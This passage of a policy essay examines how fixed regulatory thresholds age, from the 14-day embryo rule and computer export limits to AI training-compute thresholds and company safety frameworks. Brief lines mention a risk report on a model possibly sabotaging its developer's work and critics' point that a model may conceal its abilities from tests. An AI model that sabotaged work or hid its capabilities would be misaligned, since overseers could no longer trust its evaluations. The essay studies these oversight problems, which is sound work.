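In 1984, a British committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended that researchers not keep human embryos alive in the laboratory for more than 14 days after fertilisation. At about that time, a band of cells called the primitive streak appears and marks the future axis of the body. After this stage an embryo normally can't split into twins, so some people regard the stage as the beginning of an individual. The nervous system has not yet started to form. The committee accepted that development is continuous and that some people favoured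 other stages, but it wanted a precise limit to reassure the public.

Parliament wrote the limit into law in 1990. The act forbids keeping an embryo after the primitive streak appears. It treats the streak as having appeared by the end of day 14 at the latest, so an inspector can enforce the rule by counting days.

For decades the 14-day limit barely restricted researchers, because they could not keep embryos alive for much more than a week. In 2016, teams in Britain and the United States reached 12 to 13 days and stopped because of the rule. Some scientists then argued for a later limit so that they could study a stage of development that is otherwise very hard to observe. In 2021, the International Society for Stem Cell Research removed work beyond 14 days from the prohibited category in its guidelines. It called for public discussion and said that specialist reviewers could consider individual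 projects where the law and public opinion allowed, but it did not set a new limit. In 2024, Britain's fertility regulator proposed extending the limit to 28 days, which only Parliament could do.

By then researchers could also grow embryo-like structures from stem cells. These do not begin with fertilisation, so a rule that counts days from fertilisation doesn't clearly apply to them. A ban on mirror ribosomes could become outdated in the same way if someone found a way to make a mirror cell without them.

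The 14-day rule made scientists stop and argue their case in public, which is what Evans and colleagues want from a barrier, although it arguably lasted only until it began to constrain research. It is a less reassuring precedent for mirror life. Each embryo starts again at day zero, so a laboratory that exceeds the limit once doesn't bring others closer to exceeding it. But once someone publishes a way to make a mirror ribosome, every other laboratory can start from there.

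### What an early line gains and risks

The best reason to act early is that few people have much to lose yet. The two writers in Think Global Health knew of no scientist who still had the long-term goal of creating mirror life. Evans and colleagues warn that work could be hard to stop later, when researchers or companies might have invested in going further. Oehm says some possible lines are already being eroded.

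The benefits lost to an early line depend on where it goes. Suppose there is a 50% chance that mirror bacteria would be catastrophic, and that making a mirror ribosome raises the chance of someone eventually creating them by one percentage point. Making the ribosome then adds a 0.5% chance of catastrophe, so forbidding it is worthwhile if the catastrophe would be more than 200 times as bad as losing the ribosome's benefits. If Perrin is right and the 50% should be 1%, the catastrophe would have to be more than 10,000 times as bad.

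Damage to much of the living world might well be that bad. But nobody knows either probability, and a large enough catastrophe would justify banning almost any research that made it slightly more likely, so the calculation can't determine how far back the line should go.

A ban on creating mirror organisms, and on research intended to create them, is justified now because very little would be lost even if the sceptics are right. It would not stop people from making mirror ribosomes for other purposes. The case for permanently banning that work too is much weaker, because doing so would delay useful drugs on the basis of uncertain predictions. A temporary halt on making mirror ribosomes would be easier to defend, provided it had a review date and a list of the evidence that would end it.

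## What happens to a fixed numerical limit as technology advances?

A number is easier to check than a word such as "dangerous", but as technology advances, a regulator can face two problems at once. Ordinary products may come to exceed the limit, so that officials spend their time on harmless ones, which is a reason to raise it. People may also learn to do the dangerous work while staying below the limit, which is a reason to lower it.

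### US export limits on fast computers

Scientists use fast computers both to forecast the weather and to simulate nuclear explosions. For years, the United States required exporters to get a licence for any machine above a set speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) traces how successive administrations raised the limit.

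The figures for 1992 and 1994 defined a high-performance computer for exports in general. From 1996 the limit depended on the destination, and the table shows the limit for civilian buyers in a group of countries that included China, Russia, India and Pakistan. Military buyers in those countries faced a lower limit until 2000.

| Year of decision | Limit in MTOPS |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
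| 1996 | 7,000 |
| 1999 | 12,300 |
| 2000 | 20,000, then 28,000 |
| 2001 | 85,000 |
| 2002 | 190,000 |

Between 1996 and 2002, the limit rose 27-fold, doubling about every 15 months. Officials had little choice but to raise it if they wanted to keep controlling only unusual machines. Most new desktop computers in 2004 ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, or 30 to 60 times the 1992 limit. The 2002 increase was reportedly a response to Intel's Itanium chip, because a popular server with 32 of these chips reached 190,000 MTOPS.

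Buyers could also get more computing power than the limit allowed by linking several permitted machines into a cluster. A congressional committee reported in 1999 that Chinese users were doing this. This is an example of what Ovadya and Whittlestone call the composition problem, since each machine was legal to export but the combination would not have been.

The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited the government for Congress, objected repeatedly to how administrations justified raising the limits. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) found that the 1996 decision relied on a Stanford University study that had too little evidence that exports of fast computers could no longer be controlled, and that had not assessed what countries of concern could do with them. *Export Controls* (2000) added that the executive branch had never clearly stated which security interests the limits protected.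 GAO (2001) called the next increase inadequately justified, and *Export Controls* (2002) noted that the case for 190,000 MTOPS again focused on how easily people could buy such machines.

GAO had a good point, because the older machines had not become safer. McLoughlin and Fergusson repeat a story that engineers designed the F-22, then the most advanced US fighter plane, on a 958-MTOPS supercomputer. A computer of that speed was as useful for designing aircraft in 2002 as ten years earlier. The government raised the limit because it could no longer keep such machines from anyone, which was a sensible reason to stop trying but not evidence that the danger had fallen.

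Computer speed was also only part of what a weapons designer needed. The first atomic bombs were designed with slide rules, while realistic simulations of nuclear explosions depend on secret data from real tests. A fast computer was therefore most useful to countries that had already tested weapons, a difference that a limit based on speed could not reflect.

Keeping the numbers up to date was a burden. In January 2002, a Commerce Department official told Congress of a backlog of about 700 inspections of exported computers, some of them for machines no longer advanced enough to be controlled. One provision on licence processing still referred to 500 MTOPS in 2006, because officials had repeatedly overlooked it when they raised the main limit.

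### Why officials replaced the measure

By 2001, GAO, the Defense Science Board and the Center for Strategic and International Studies had recommended abandoning MTOPS. The Center thought no single number could describe the performance of a modern computer system. Supporters of MTOPS replied that an imperfect measure was better than none. President Clinton favoured ending the controls altogether, but a 1997 law required him to keep them.

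The government finally changed the unit in 2006. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that the old formula could not properly distinguish clusters of cheap processors from vector supercomputers, which were specialised and had greater military value. The old formula also counted the short, simple operations that ordinary chips now performed in large numbers for video and sound, which could make a machine seem twice as capable of scientific work.

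The new measure, Adjusted Peak Performance, counts only high-precision arithmetic. Officials multiply a computer's peak speed in teraflops (trillions of arithmetic operations per second) by 0.9 if it uses vector processors and by 0.3 if it doesn't. The new limit was 0.75 weighted teraflops, which a vector machine reached at about 0.83 teraflops and an ordinary cluster at 2.5. The cluster could therefore be three times as fast as the vector machine before its seller needed a licence.

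This came closer to what the government wanted to control, but technology kept advancing. Officials chose 0.75 partly because China already had clusters among the world's 500 fastest computers. The countries that coordinate these controls agreed to raise the limit in December 2009, according to Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers*.

### Encryption keys

In the same years, the United States limited the strength of encryption that companies could export, so that its intelligence agencies could still read foreign messages. It measured strength by the length of the secret key in bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a 40-bit key has about a trillion possibilities and a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many.

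From 1992, companies could easily export software with 40-bit keys. As computers became faster, these keys protected users less, so the unchanged limit became stricter in practice every year. In January 1997, a graduate student used a network of university workstations to find a 40-bit key in three and a half hours. The government had just begun to allow 56-bit keys, but only for companies that promised to develop a way for the authorities to recover them.

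In July 1998, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, found a 56-bit key in less than three days with a machine that cost under $250,000. The same machine could have tried every 40-bit key in about 12 seconds. The government dropped the key-recovery condition for 56-bit products later that year. In January 2000, it allowed companies to export retail encryption products with keys of any length to most countries after a one-time review.

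Faster computers were only one reason for the change. Foreign companies were selling strong encryption, online shops needed it, and a US appeals court had ruled in 1999 that the restrictions on publishing encryption source code violated free speech. In 2015, years after the rule ended, researchers found that many websites still accepted the weak keys, and that an attacker could trick some browsers into using them.

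### Why the 20% line for uranium has lasted

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and most power reactors use fuel enriched to 3–5%. By international convention, uranium enriched to 20% or more is "highly enriched". This threshold dates from the mid-1950s, when the United States began supplying fuel to research reactors abroad. The International Atomic Energy Agency still uses it, aiming to detect the diversion of fresh highly enriched uranium within about a month but allowing about a year for less enriched material.

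The amount of material a bomb needs increases gradually as enrichment falls, and below roughly 20% it becomes impractically large. The 20% limit is a convention that divides a gradual change in two, as a line after paper 5 would in the voice-cloning series.

The 20% limit on uranium enrichment has lasted about 70 years because the link between enrichment and explosive power is set by physics. Uranium enriched to 20% behaves as it did in 1955, and two competent laboratories will measure the same percentage. Centrifuges have made enrichment cheaper and easier to hide, so more countries can produce dangerous material, but they haven't changed how explosive uranium is at a given level of enrichment. The value of a computing operation, however, isn't fixed, because better software can get more out of each one.

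It also helped that few people had a legitimate reason to come near the enrichment limit. Ordinary reactor fuel is far below it, whereas every generation of desktop computers moved closer to the export limit. This may be changing, because some new reactor designs need fuel enriched to just under 20%. Kemp, Lyman and colleagues (2024), in *The Weapons Potential of High-Assay Low-Enriched Uranium*, argue that large stocks of such fuel could be used for weapons, and suggest restricting power reactor fuel to less than about 10% to 12% enrichment.

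The percentage can also mislead people about how long a country would need to reach weapons grade. A country that has enriched uranium to 20% has already done about nine tenths of the work.

### Limits on the computing used to train AI

Lawmakers in Europe and California have used training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations it takes to train a model, to decide which AI models need special rules. For a typical language model, this is about six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations. Adding two trillion tokens would raise the total to just over 10²⁵, the limit in the EU's AI Act.

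A general-purpose model above that limit is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities" and therefore to pose a systemic risk. Its developer must assess and reduce dangers including chemical and biological incidents, cyber offences and loss of human control (Financial Express, *Europe's stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*). Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their availability and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

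The presumption is a starting point. A developer may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the limit, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) notes. The Commission may also designate a less compute-intensive model as posing systemic risk if it has an equivalent impact.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its limit at 10²⁶ operations, ten times higher than the EU's, and counts later fine-tuning as well as the original training. Developers of models above the limit must publish a report when they release one and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. Unlike the EU law, SB 53 doesn't let officials extend its rules to a dangerous model below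 the limit.

The two laws also differ in who can change the number. Article 51 of the EU act requires the Commission to amend the limit when necessary to reflect the state of the art, including better algorithms and more efficient hardware. The Commission can do so by a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology will review the definitions every year and make recommendations, but only the legislature can change them.

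Neither number appears to have changed by late November 2026. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted the EU to raise its limit to spare local companies. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had still not committed to one in April 2026. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes that the EU's Digital Omnibus, which amended the AI Act in July, postponed the rules for high-risk systems but left the duties on general-purpose models in force.

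### The same capability for less computing

Suppose a model needs 10²⁵ operations today to acquire a dangerous capability, and better training methods cut the requirement to a third each year. After three years, developers would need 10²⁵ divided by 27, or about 3.7 × 10²³ operations. If the requirement fell sixfold each year, they would need about 4.6 × 10²². Both models would fall far below the EU limit, although they could do everything the original could.

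A capability that once required California's 10²⁶ operations would fit under the EU's 10²⁵ after about two years at the slower of these rates, or 15 months at the faster.

Published estimates of this rate vary. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that the computing needed to match a well-known image classifier had halved every 16 months since 2012, a 1.7-fold reduction per year. For language models, *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated a halving every eight months, with a 95% range of five to 14 months. That is a 2.8-fold reduction per year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed about fourfold per year in a January 2025 essay on export controls. Sixfold is therefore a fast but not absurd assumption.

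Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that much of the past gain in algorithmic efficiency came from changes that help large models far more than small ones. If they are right, the computing needed for a modest capability falls more slowly than the usual average figures suggest.

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, with 37 billion active parameters on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations for the original GPT-4, released 21 months earlier. V3 matched or beat GPT-4 on many public tests with about a sixth of the computing, and stayed below the EU limit.

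Developers can also improve a model after its main training. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining*, examined techniques such as teaching a model to use software tools. Most helped as much as a fivefold increase in training compute, and some as much as a twentyfold increase, while any extra training typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. SB 53 counts the operations used for fine-tuning, but such a small addition would rarely take a model over the limit. Neither law counts the computing used when someone runs the model, which made a large difference in AISI's simulated network attack.

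### More models above the limit

Companies are spending more on training, so more models exceed the limit even as equally capable models become possible below it. Epoch AI had counted over 30 models above 10²⁵ operations by June 2025. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 will exceed 10²⁶ (90% ranges). It also forecasts that the number of new models above each limit will grow every year.

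The European Commission intended its limit to catch the most advanced models. In *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), it said that only a handful of companies were then developing such models, but that this might change. A limit that catches 200 models would no longer single out the most advanced ones.

One remedy is to tie the limit to the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning calculate that a rule covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest would catch about 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. That would keep the regulator's workload steady. But it would repeat the mistake GAO found in the computer limits, since a model could fall outside the rule merely because someone else had trained a larger one.

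### A useful filter and a poor measure of danger

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) defend compute limits as a first filter. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, whereas a threshold based on the finished model's capabilities can't be checked that early. The calculation is inexpensive, and the limit spares small companies, which can't afford training runs large enough to reach it. Heim and Koessler think regulators should use compute limits to decide which models to examine more closely, and should base safety requirements on other evidence.

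Hooker (2024) objects in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. A small model trained on the genetic sequences of viruses may be more worrying than a large one trained on novels. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI accounted for this by requiring companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, or above 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The European Commission also accepts that a model below its compute limit can pose a systemic risk, for example if it reaches many people or developers combine it with other software.

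Compute is also harder to verify than to calculate. Outsiders usually have to rely on the developer's own figure. In November 2026, campaigners and members of the European Parliament urged the EU to develop the capacity to check such claims (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

Hooker's criticism would be decisive against a ban on every model above 10²⁵ operations, but it is weaker against the present laws, which only require the developer of a harmless model above the limit to do tests and paperwork. Dangerous models below the limit are the greater worry, and the EU's power to designate them gives its law a clear advantage over SB 53.

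The history of computer exports suggests that regulators will raise limits more often than they lower them. Companies notice at once when a limit is too low, and governments may speak for them, as France and Germany did. Few people complain about a model the rules don't cover until it has done harm. Regulators could resist some of this pressure by recording what a limit is meant to cover and why, so that anyone who wants to raise it has to show that the danger has receded.

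## Can AI developers tell when a model has crossed a danger threshold?

Because training compute is only a rough guide to danger, AI companies set most of their own limits by what a model can do. They publish these limits in safety frameworks, which state what safeguards each capability requires. Anthropic introduced the first framework in September 2023, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish one. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). In several of the most important cases so far, the developer could not tell whether its model had crossed the limit and added the safeguards as a precaution.

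### How a safety framework works

A typical framework leads from an imagined attack to a set of safeguards. For biological weapons, the steps are roughly these:

1. The company describes a threat scenario. Meta's framework, for example, imagines small groups with low or moderate skill carrying out complex laboratory work.
2. It sets a capability threshold, the point at which a model without safeguards would make that scenario too likely.
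3. It tests the model with written questions, attempts by specialists to obtain dangerous answers, and trials in which beginners work with or without the model.
4. It leaves a safety margin, because models improve between tests and testers can miss things.
5. Senior managers weigh the evidence and decide whether the model has reached the threshold.
6. If it has, the company adds safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous answers and better protection against theft of the model's weights.

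Most frameworks also cover the case where a model reaches a threshold before the safeguards are ready. METR found that nine of the twelve frameworks include conditions for halting a model's deployment, and eight include conditions for halting its development.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, explains in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) why most companies set thresholds for capabilities rather than risk. A limit on risk would be more direct, but capabilities are easier to measure. Aviation regulators can cap the probability of a catastrophic failure per flight hour because they have long records of how aircraft fail, and AI developers have no such records. The Forum leaves open how a company should determine that a model has crossed a capability threshold.

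Gradual progress makes the safety margin more important. Anthropic's original policy called for a margin wide enough that a model would stay below the threshold even if its developers scaled it up sixfold. In its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) admits that by 2024 it could not confidently predict such margins and had relied on rough estimates in one area. It considered the risk minimal because capabilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale, though they do not always do so.

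Whether the margin is wide enough also depends on how fast the field moves. Suppose effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more computing power, grows ninefold a year. A company that tests every six months, the interval Anthropic adopted in 2024, would see threefold growth between tests, well within a sixfold margin. If progress became twice as fast, effective compute would grow ninefold in six months, and a model could pass through the whole margin before the next test.

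### How much help is "significant"?

Biological thresholds depend on a few vague words. All the companies reviewed in the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) set their limit at "significant", "meaningful" or "material" uplift. The table shows how five of them worded a main threshold in May 2025.

| Company | Who gets the help | How much help counts |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | People who are not experts in the subject | "Material uplift" that lets them reliably produce and deploy a weapon |
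| Anthropic | People with basic scientific or technical training | Enough to "significantly assist" them in obtaining, producing or deploying one |
| Google DeepMind | Someone with few resources | Significant help that brings a "substantial increase" in the ability to cause mass casualties |
| Microsoft ("High") | Experts developing a new threat, or people with some scientific training developing a known one | "Meaningful uplift" |
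| OpenAI ("High") | Novices with basic relevant training | "Meaningful" assistance that enables them to create known threats |

Suppose 10% of beginners complete a laboratory task without a model and 15% complete it with one. The model has raised the success rate by half, or by five percentage points. These definitions include no cutoff for a "significant" increase, so more data would not settle whether this one qualifies.

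Companies seldom have data that good anyway. A trial would need nearly 700 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 15%. The randomised trial of beginners in the summer of 2025 had fewer than 80 in each group. So developers combine several kinds of weaker evidence, and the Frontier Model Forum concedes that nobody yet knows which combination is enough.

Even numerical thresholds require judgement. In February 2026, Anthropic set a threshold for AI that could compress two years of AI progress into one. Readers noticed that this could mean doubling either the pace of AI progress or the productivity of researchers. The two differ because researchers who work twice as fast may still have to wait for computers. In April, Anthropic clarified that it meant the pace of AI progress. Applying the threshold still requires estimating how fast AI would have advanced without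 contributing to its own development.

### Decisions from May 2025 to September 2026

Anthropic made the first prominent precautionary decision in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards. These are meant mainly to stop people with modest resources from using a model to make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic said it had not established that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, but could no longer clearly rule it out as it had for earlier models. It knew the model's knowledge of the subject had improved and, as a precaution, assumed this knowledge might give a beginner significant practical help.

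OpenAI did much the same two months later, in July 2025, when it treated ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer, as "High" in biology and chemistry. Earlier that year, in a passage that METR reproduces, it had described versions of its deep research tool without safeguards as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. OpenAI acknowledged in ChatGPT agent's system card that it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm, and it based the rating on how close earlier systems had come.

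In February 2026, OpenAI rated its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex "High" in cybersecurity, the first time it had given any launch that cybersecurity rating. OpenAI uses "High" for capabilities that significantly increase existing routes to severe harm, so it had to judge how much more an attacker could do with the model. It wasn't sure the model met that threshold, and again applied the rating as a precaution.

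Anthropic faced a similar doubt that month but decided the other way. One of its thresholds covered models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. On 10 February, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold. It admitted that a crossing was becoming harder to rule out and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. It published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work, as it had promised to do for models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

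Two weeks later, a new version of the policy dropped the entry-level threshold and kept only the harder one, about compressing two years of progress into one. Anthropic made this change just as it was struggling to say that its models were still below the entry-level threshold, though the timing doesn't prove that it changed the policy to avoid a crossing.

The next disputed level, "Critical", was more serious. OpenAI reserves it for capabilities that could create a kind of threat with no real precedent. A "High" model needs safeguards before release, while a "Critical" one also needs them during development. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its unreleased GPT-6 Astra had reached this level in cybersecurity. Reuters reported that the company had paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI named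 Astra the first model to reach the "Critical" level.

In August, OpenAI acted on the possibility that the model had crossed the threshold, and 25 days later it concluded that the model had. Acting early made sense because the danger at this level can begin inside the company. If OpenAI had waited for certainty, its staff might have spent those weeks working with a "Critical" model under weaker controls.

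Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, had reached the company's threshold for known types of chemical and biological weapon, but not its threshold for new ones. The first conclusion required little change, because safeguards for that level had existed since Opus 4. The second was harder to support. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a model crosses the threshold for new weapons if it lets a well-funded team do work that would otherwise require recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists, whose scarcity is now the main obstacle.

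Nobody can directly test whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, because a full test would mean developing the weapon. Developers have to infer the answer from how the model performs on separate parts of the work, and assume that they have found the parts where specialists matter most.

The wording had also changed during the year. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), in force from April, set the limit at "significantly" helping expert-backed teams to cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. The July version is stricter in one way, because it includes weapons whose effects would be only comparable to COVID-19. But it is also looser, since a model that saved a team years of work without replacing its specialist might count as significant help under the old wording but would not meet the new definition. The new wording is clearer, but the change makes the finding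 on Opus 5.5 hard to compare with earlier findings.

### Anthropic's "zone of ambiguity"

By February 2026, Anthropic had concluded that its approach was not working as planned. In its post on version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic (2026) said that capability levels set in advance were "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. Some models had clearly come close to a threshold, but Anthropic could not tell whether they had crossed it.

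Biology was Anthropic's main example of this "zone of ambiguity". Its models now passed most of the tests that were quick and easy to run, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing these tests did not show that the risk was high, because answering questions is different from succeeding in a laboratory. Longer studies might settle the matter, but companies release more powerful models before researchers can finish one. The AI Security Institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. If a study takes nine months and abilities grow at that rate, the newest models will handle tasks nearly four times as long by the time the results arrive.

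This uncertainty mattered because Anthropic had hoped to use its thresholds both to trigger its own safeguards and to persuade other companies and governments to act, by showing them evidence that a model had crossed one. Some of the later safeguards, such as protecting a model against the most capable state hackers, were probably beyond any single company. But a company that isn't sure its own model is dangerous can hardly persuade a competitor to accept large costs, or a legislature to impose them. Anthropic concedes that its doubts left it with "a weak external case".

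Anthropic says it also rewrote the policy because the political climate was hostile to regulation and because it could not meet some requirements at the higher levels alone. Better tests would not have solved either problem. The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what others do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also replaces fixed lists of future safeguards with a duty to make a strong argument that the risk is under control. The drawback, which Anthropic recognises, is that companies may have very different ideas of what makes an argument strong.

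Anthropic's explanation is believable, partly because it is embarrassing for a company that had built its policy around these thresholds. Faster and more realistic trials would solve only one of the two problems it covers, which is measuring how much a model helps. The other is deciding how much help is "significant", and Anthropic could have done that in 2023.

### What acting early gains and loses

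It is sensible for a company to add safeguards before it is sure it needs them when unnecessary safeguards would impose little burden. The rule for withholding papers on voice cloning applies here too, with *B* as the burden of unnecessary safeguards and *H* as the harm that necessary ones would prevent. If *H* is 99 times *B*, a company should add safeguards once the probability that they are needed exceeds 1%. Anthropic found that the burden of introducing its ASL-3 safeguards was reasonable, so waiting for proof that Opus 4 needed them would have been a mistake.

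Suppose that at higher levels the only adequate safeguard is to stop development, and that stopping costs a quarter as much as the harm it would prevent. The company should then stop only if the probability is above 20%. It is also likely to stop later than the public would want, because it bears the full cost of lost sales but only part of the harm from an attack. This may be why companies have been quick to take precautions that let them keep selling their models.

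Acting early also makes the threshold less informative. Imagine a company that releases ten models. The chance that a model has crossed the threshold is 5% for model 1 and rises by ten percentage points each time, to 95% for model 10. If the company adds safeguards once the chance reaches 15%, it will rate model 2 and every later model "High", so the same rating will cover chances from 15% to 95%.

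Outsiders then learn only that the chance is at least 15%. A government willing to pass a law once the danger was more likely than not would want to know when the chance passed 50%, between models 5 and 6. But the company would have made its one striking announcement four models earlier, too early to persuade anyone, and the label would stay the same as the chance continued to rise gradually.

Later experience may not help much in judging whether a model crossed the threshold. If the company rates several models "High" and no attack follows, either the safeguards worked or the models were never dangerous enough to need them. In either case, people may start to ignore the label.

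A company can keep the protection and restore much of the information by publishing its estimate of the probability, or at least by using different labels for "we cannot rule it out" and "we believe it has happened". OpenAI made roughly this distinction in its two statements about Astra. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months and has promised to say there when it thinks its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms. Outsiders could learn more from this than from a rating, if they have reason to trust the company's judgement of its own products.

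### How outsiders judge the frameworks

That trust is the main concern of Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, who assessed the new policy for GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, they point out that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause. A vague threshold makes this worse, because a company that doesn't want to declare that a model has crossed it can usually find a reasonable argument that the model hasn't.

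The new policy weakens that incentive by removing the implied promise to pause if Anthropic could not keep risks acceptable. Williams and Freund disliked this at first. A pause would have been a credible sign that the company took the danger seriously. A report in which the company admits to unacceptable risk but justifies release will not have the same effect. They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without publishing similar reports.

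On balance they came to prefer the new version, because they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause and thought an honest policy was better than a promise it would not keep. They still criticize how much the company evaluates itself. Version 3.0 required an outside review only if a report covered extremely capable models and left out important information. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, the power to request such reviews. This is an improvement, but bodies connected to Anthropic still decide whether to seek an outside review.

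Their case for honesty is persuasive but incomplete. Dropping a promise that nobody believed does little harm, though it leaves unclear what would now make Anthropic stop. The policy does commit the company to delay in some circumstances that depend on its competitors, and allows it to pause at any other time it chooses.

In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer object that companies treat test results as the upper limit of what a model can do, when a test can only show a minimum. A model that fails a test may succeed later with better tools or further training, or may have concealed its ability. They wrote the paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, but the paper gives only their own views.

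They therefore want companies to estimate how often their tests miss a dangerous capability. Suppose that before testing there is a 30% chance that a model has crossed a threshold. The test misses 20% of real crossings and raises a false alarm for 10% of models that haven't crossed. If the model passes, the chance that it has crossed falls to about 9%. That is a useful reduction, but the remaining risk is considerable, and a company can't calculate it without knowing how often its test misses a crossing.

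Collman and colleagues found that none of the five frameworks they examined provided for estimating such probabilities or stated how much risk would be acceptable. They argue that even a guess to the nearest factor of ten is useful, because a 20% chance of disaster calls for different decisions from a 0.2% chance. They are right, and the precautionary ratings support them, since a company that cannot rule something out must already have some idea of how likely it is. Some of their evidence is out of date, because they reviewed OpenAI's December 2023 framework and an Anthropic policy from before the 2026 rewrite.

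A broader study, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), reached a similar conclusion. It scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, OpenAI had 33%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so much of the gap could be closed without new science.

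The scores were particularly low for risk tolerance, the greatest risk a company is willing to accept. All twelve companies scored below 25%. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but does not say how probable such harm must be to be unacceptable. No company stated a tolerance that combined severity with probability, or set a measurable target for its safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to bypass them.

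These percentages rate only the written frameworks, so a company would score well for a detailed framework it ignored and badly for a short one, even if its internal procedures were careful. The researchers also used judgement in scoring, and their organisation, SaferAI, had helped write the framework of G42, which came third. They scored Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which predates the rewrite. These limitations don't much affect their finding on risk tolerance, because anyone can check whether a document contains a probability.

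"Significant" would have a definite meaning if a company stated how much added risk it would accept. Suppose 1,000 people a year would try to make a certain weapon, each with a one-in-a-million chance of success, and a model without safeguards raised that chance to three in a million. The model would add about 0.2 percentage points to the yearly chance of an attack. A company that accepted no more than 0.1 points would need safeguards. Safeguards that prevented 60% of the added risk would be enough, because they would reduce it to 0.08 points. These inputs would be uncertain, but critics could dispute each one separately, and everyone could see if the company later raised its limit.

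Companies may have reasons to avoid setting specific capability thresholds. Stelling and colleagues describe how xAI included them in a draft of its framework and removed them from the final version in August 2025. xAI's Grok 4 model, released the month before, had already exceeded the draft's cybersecurity limits.

The law could strengthen the temptation to keep thresholds vague. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer breaks its own framework, though what counts as a breach is still unclear. A regulator would find it harder to show that a company misjudged what was "significant" than that it missed a numerical target. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is better designed in this respect. As METR notes, companies that sign it must define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that their model has not yet reached.

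## What should each new release be compared with?

A company that promises to act when a model gives "significant" uplift must decide what to measure the uplift against. It can compare the model with the tools people already have, or with what people could do before such models existed. Early in a gradual advance, both comparisons give nearly the same answer. After years of small advances, a new release may look harmless compared with existing tools but far over the limit compared with what people could do before such models existed.

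### The case for marginal risk

Marginal risk is the extra risk a release creates, given what people could already do without it. If the yearly chance of some harm is 2% without the release and 2.5% with it, the marginal risk is half a percentage point.

The argument for judging releases this way is that withholding what is already available protects nobody. Suppose anyone can download a free program whose cloned voices fool 80% of listeners. If a laboratory withholds a second program that is just as convincing and easy to use, fraudsters can still use the first, but patients who would have preferred the second program's voices must go without them.

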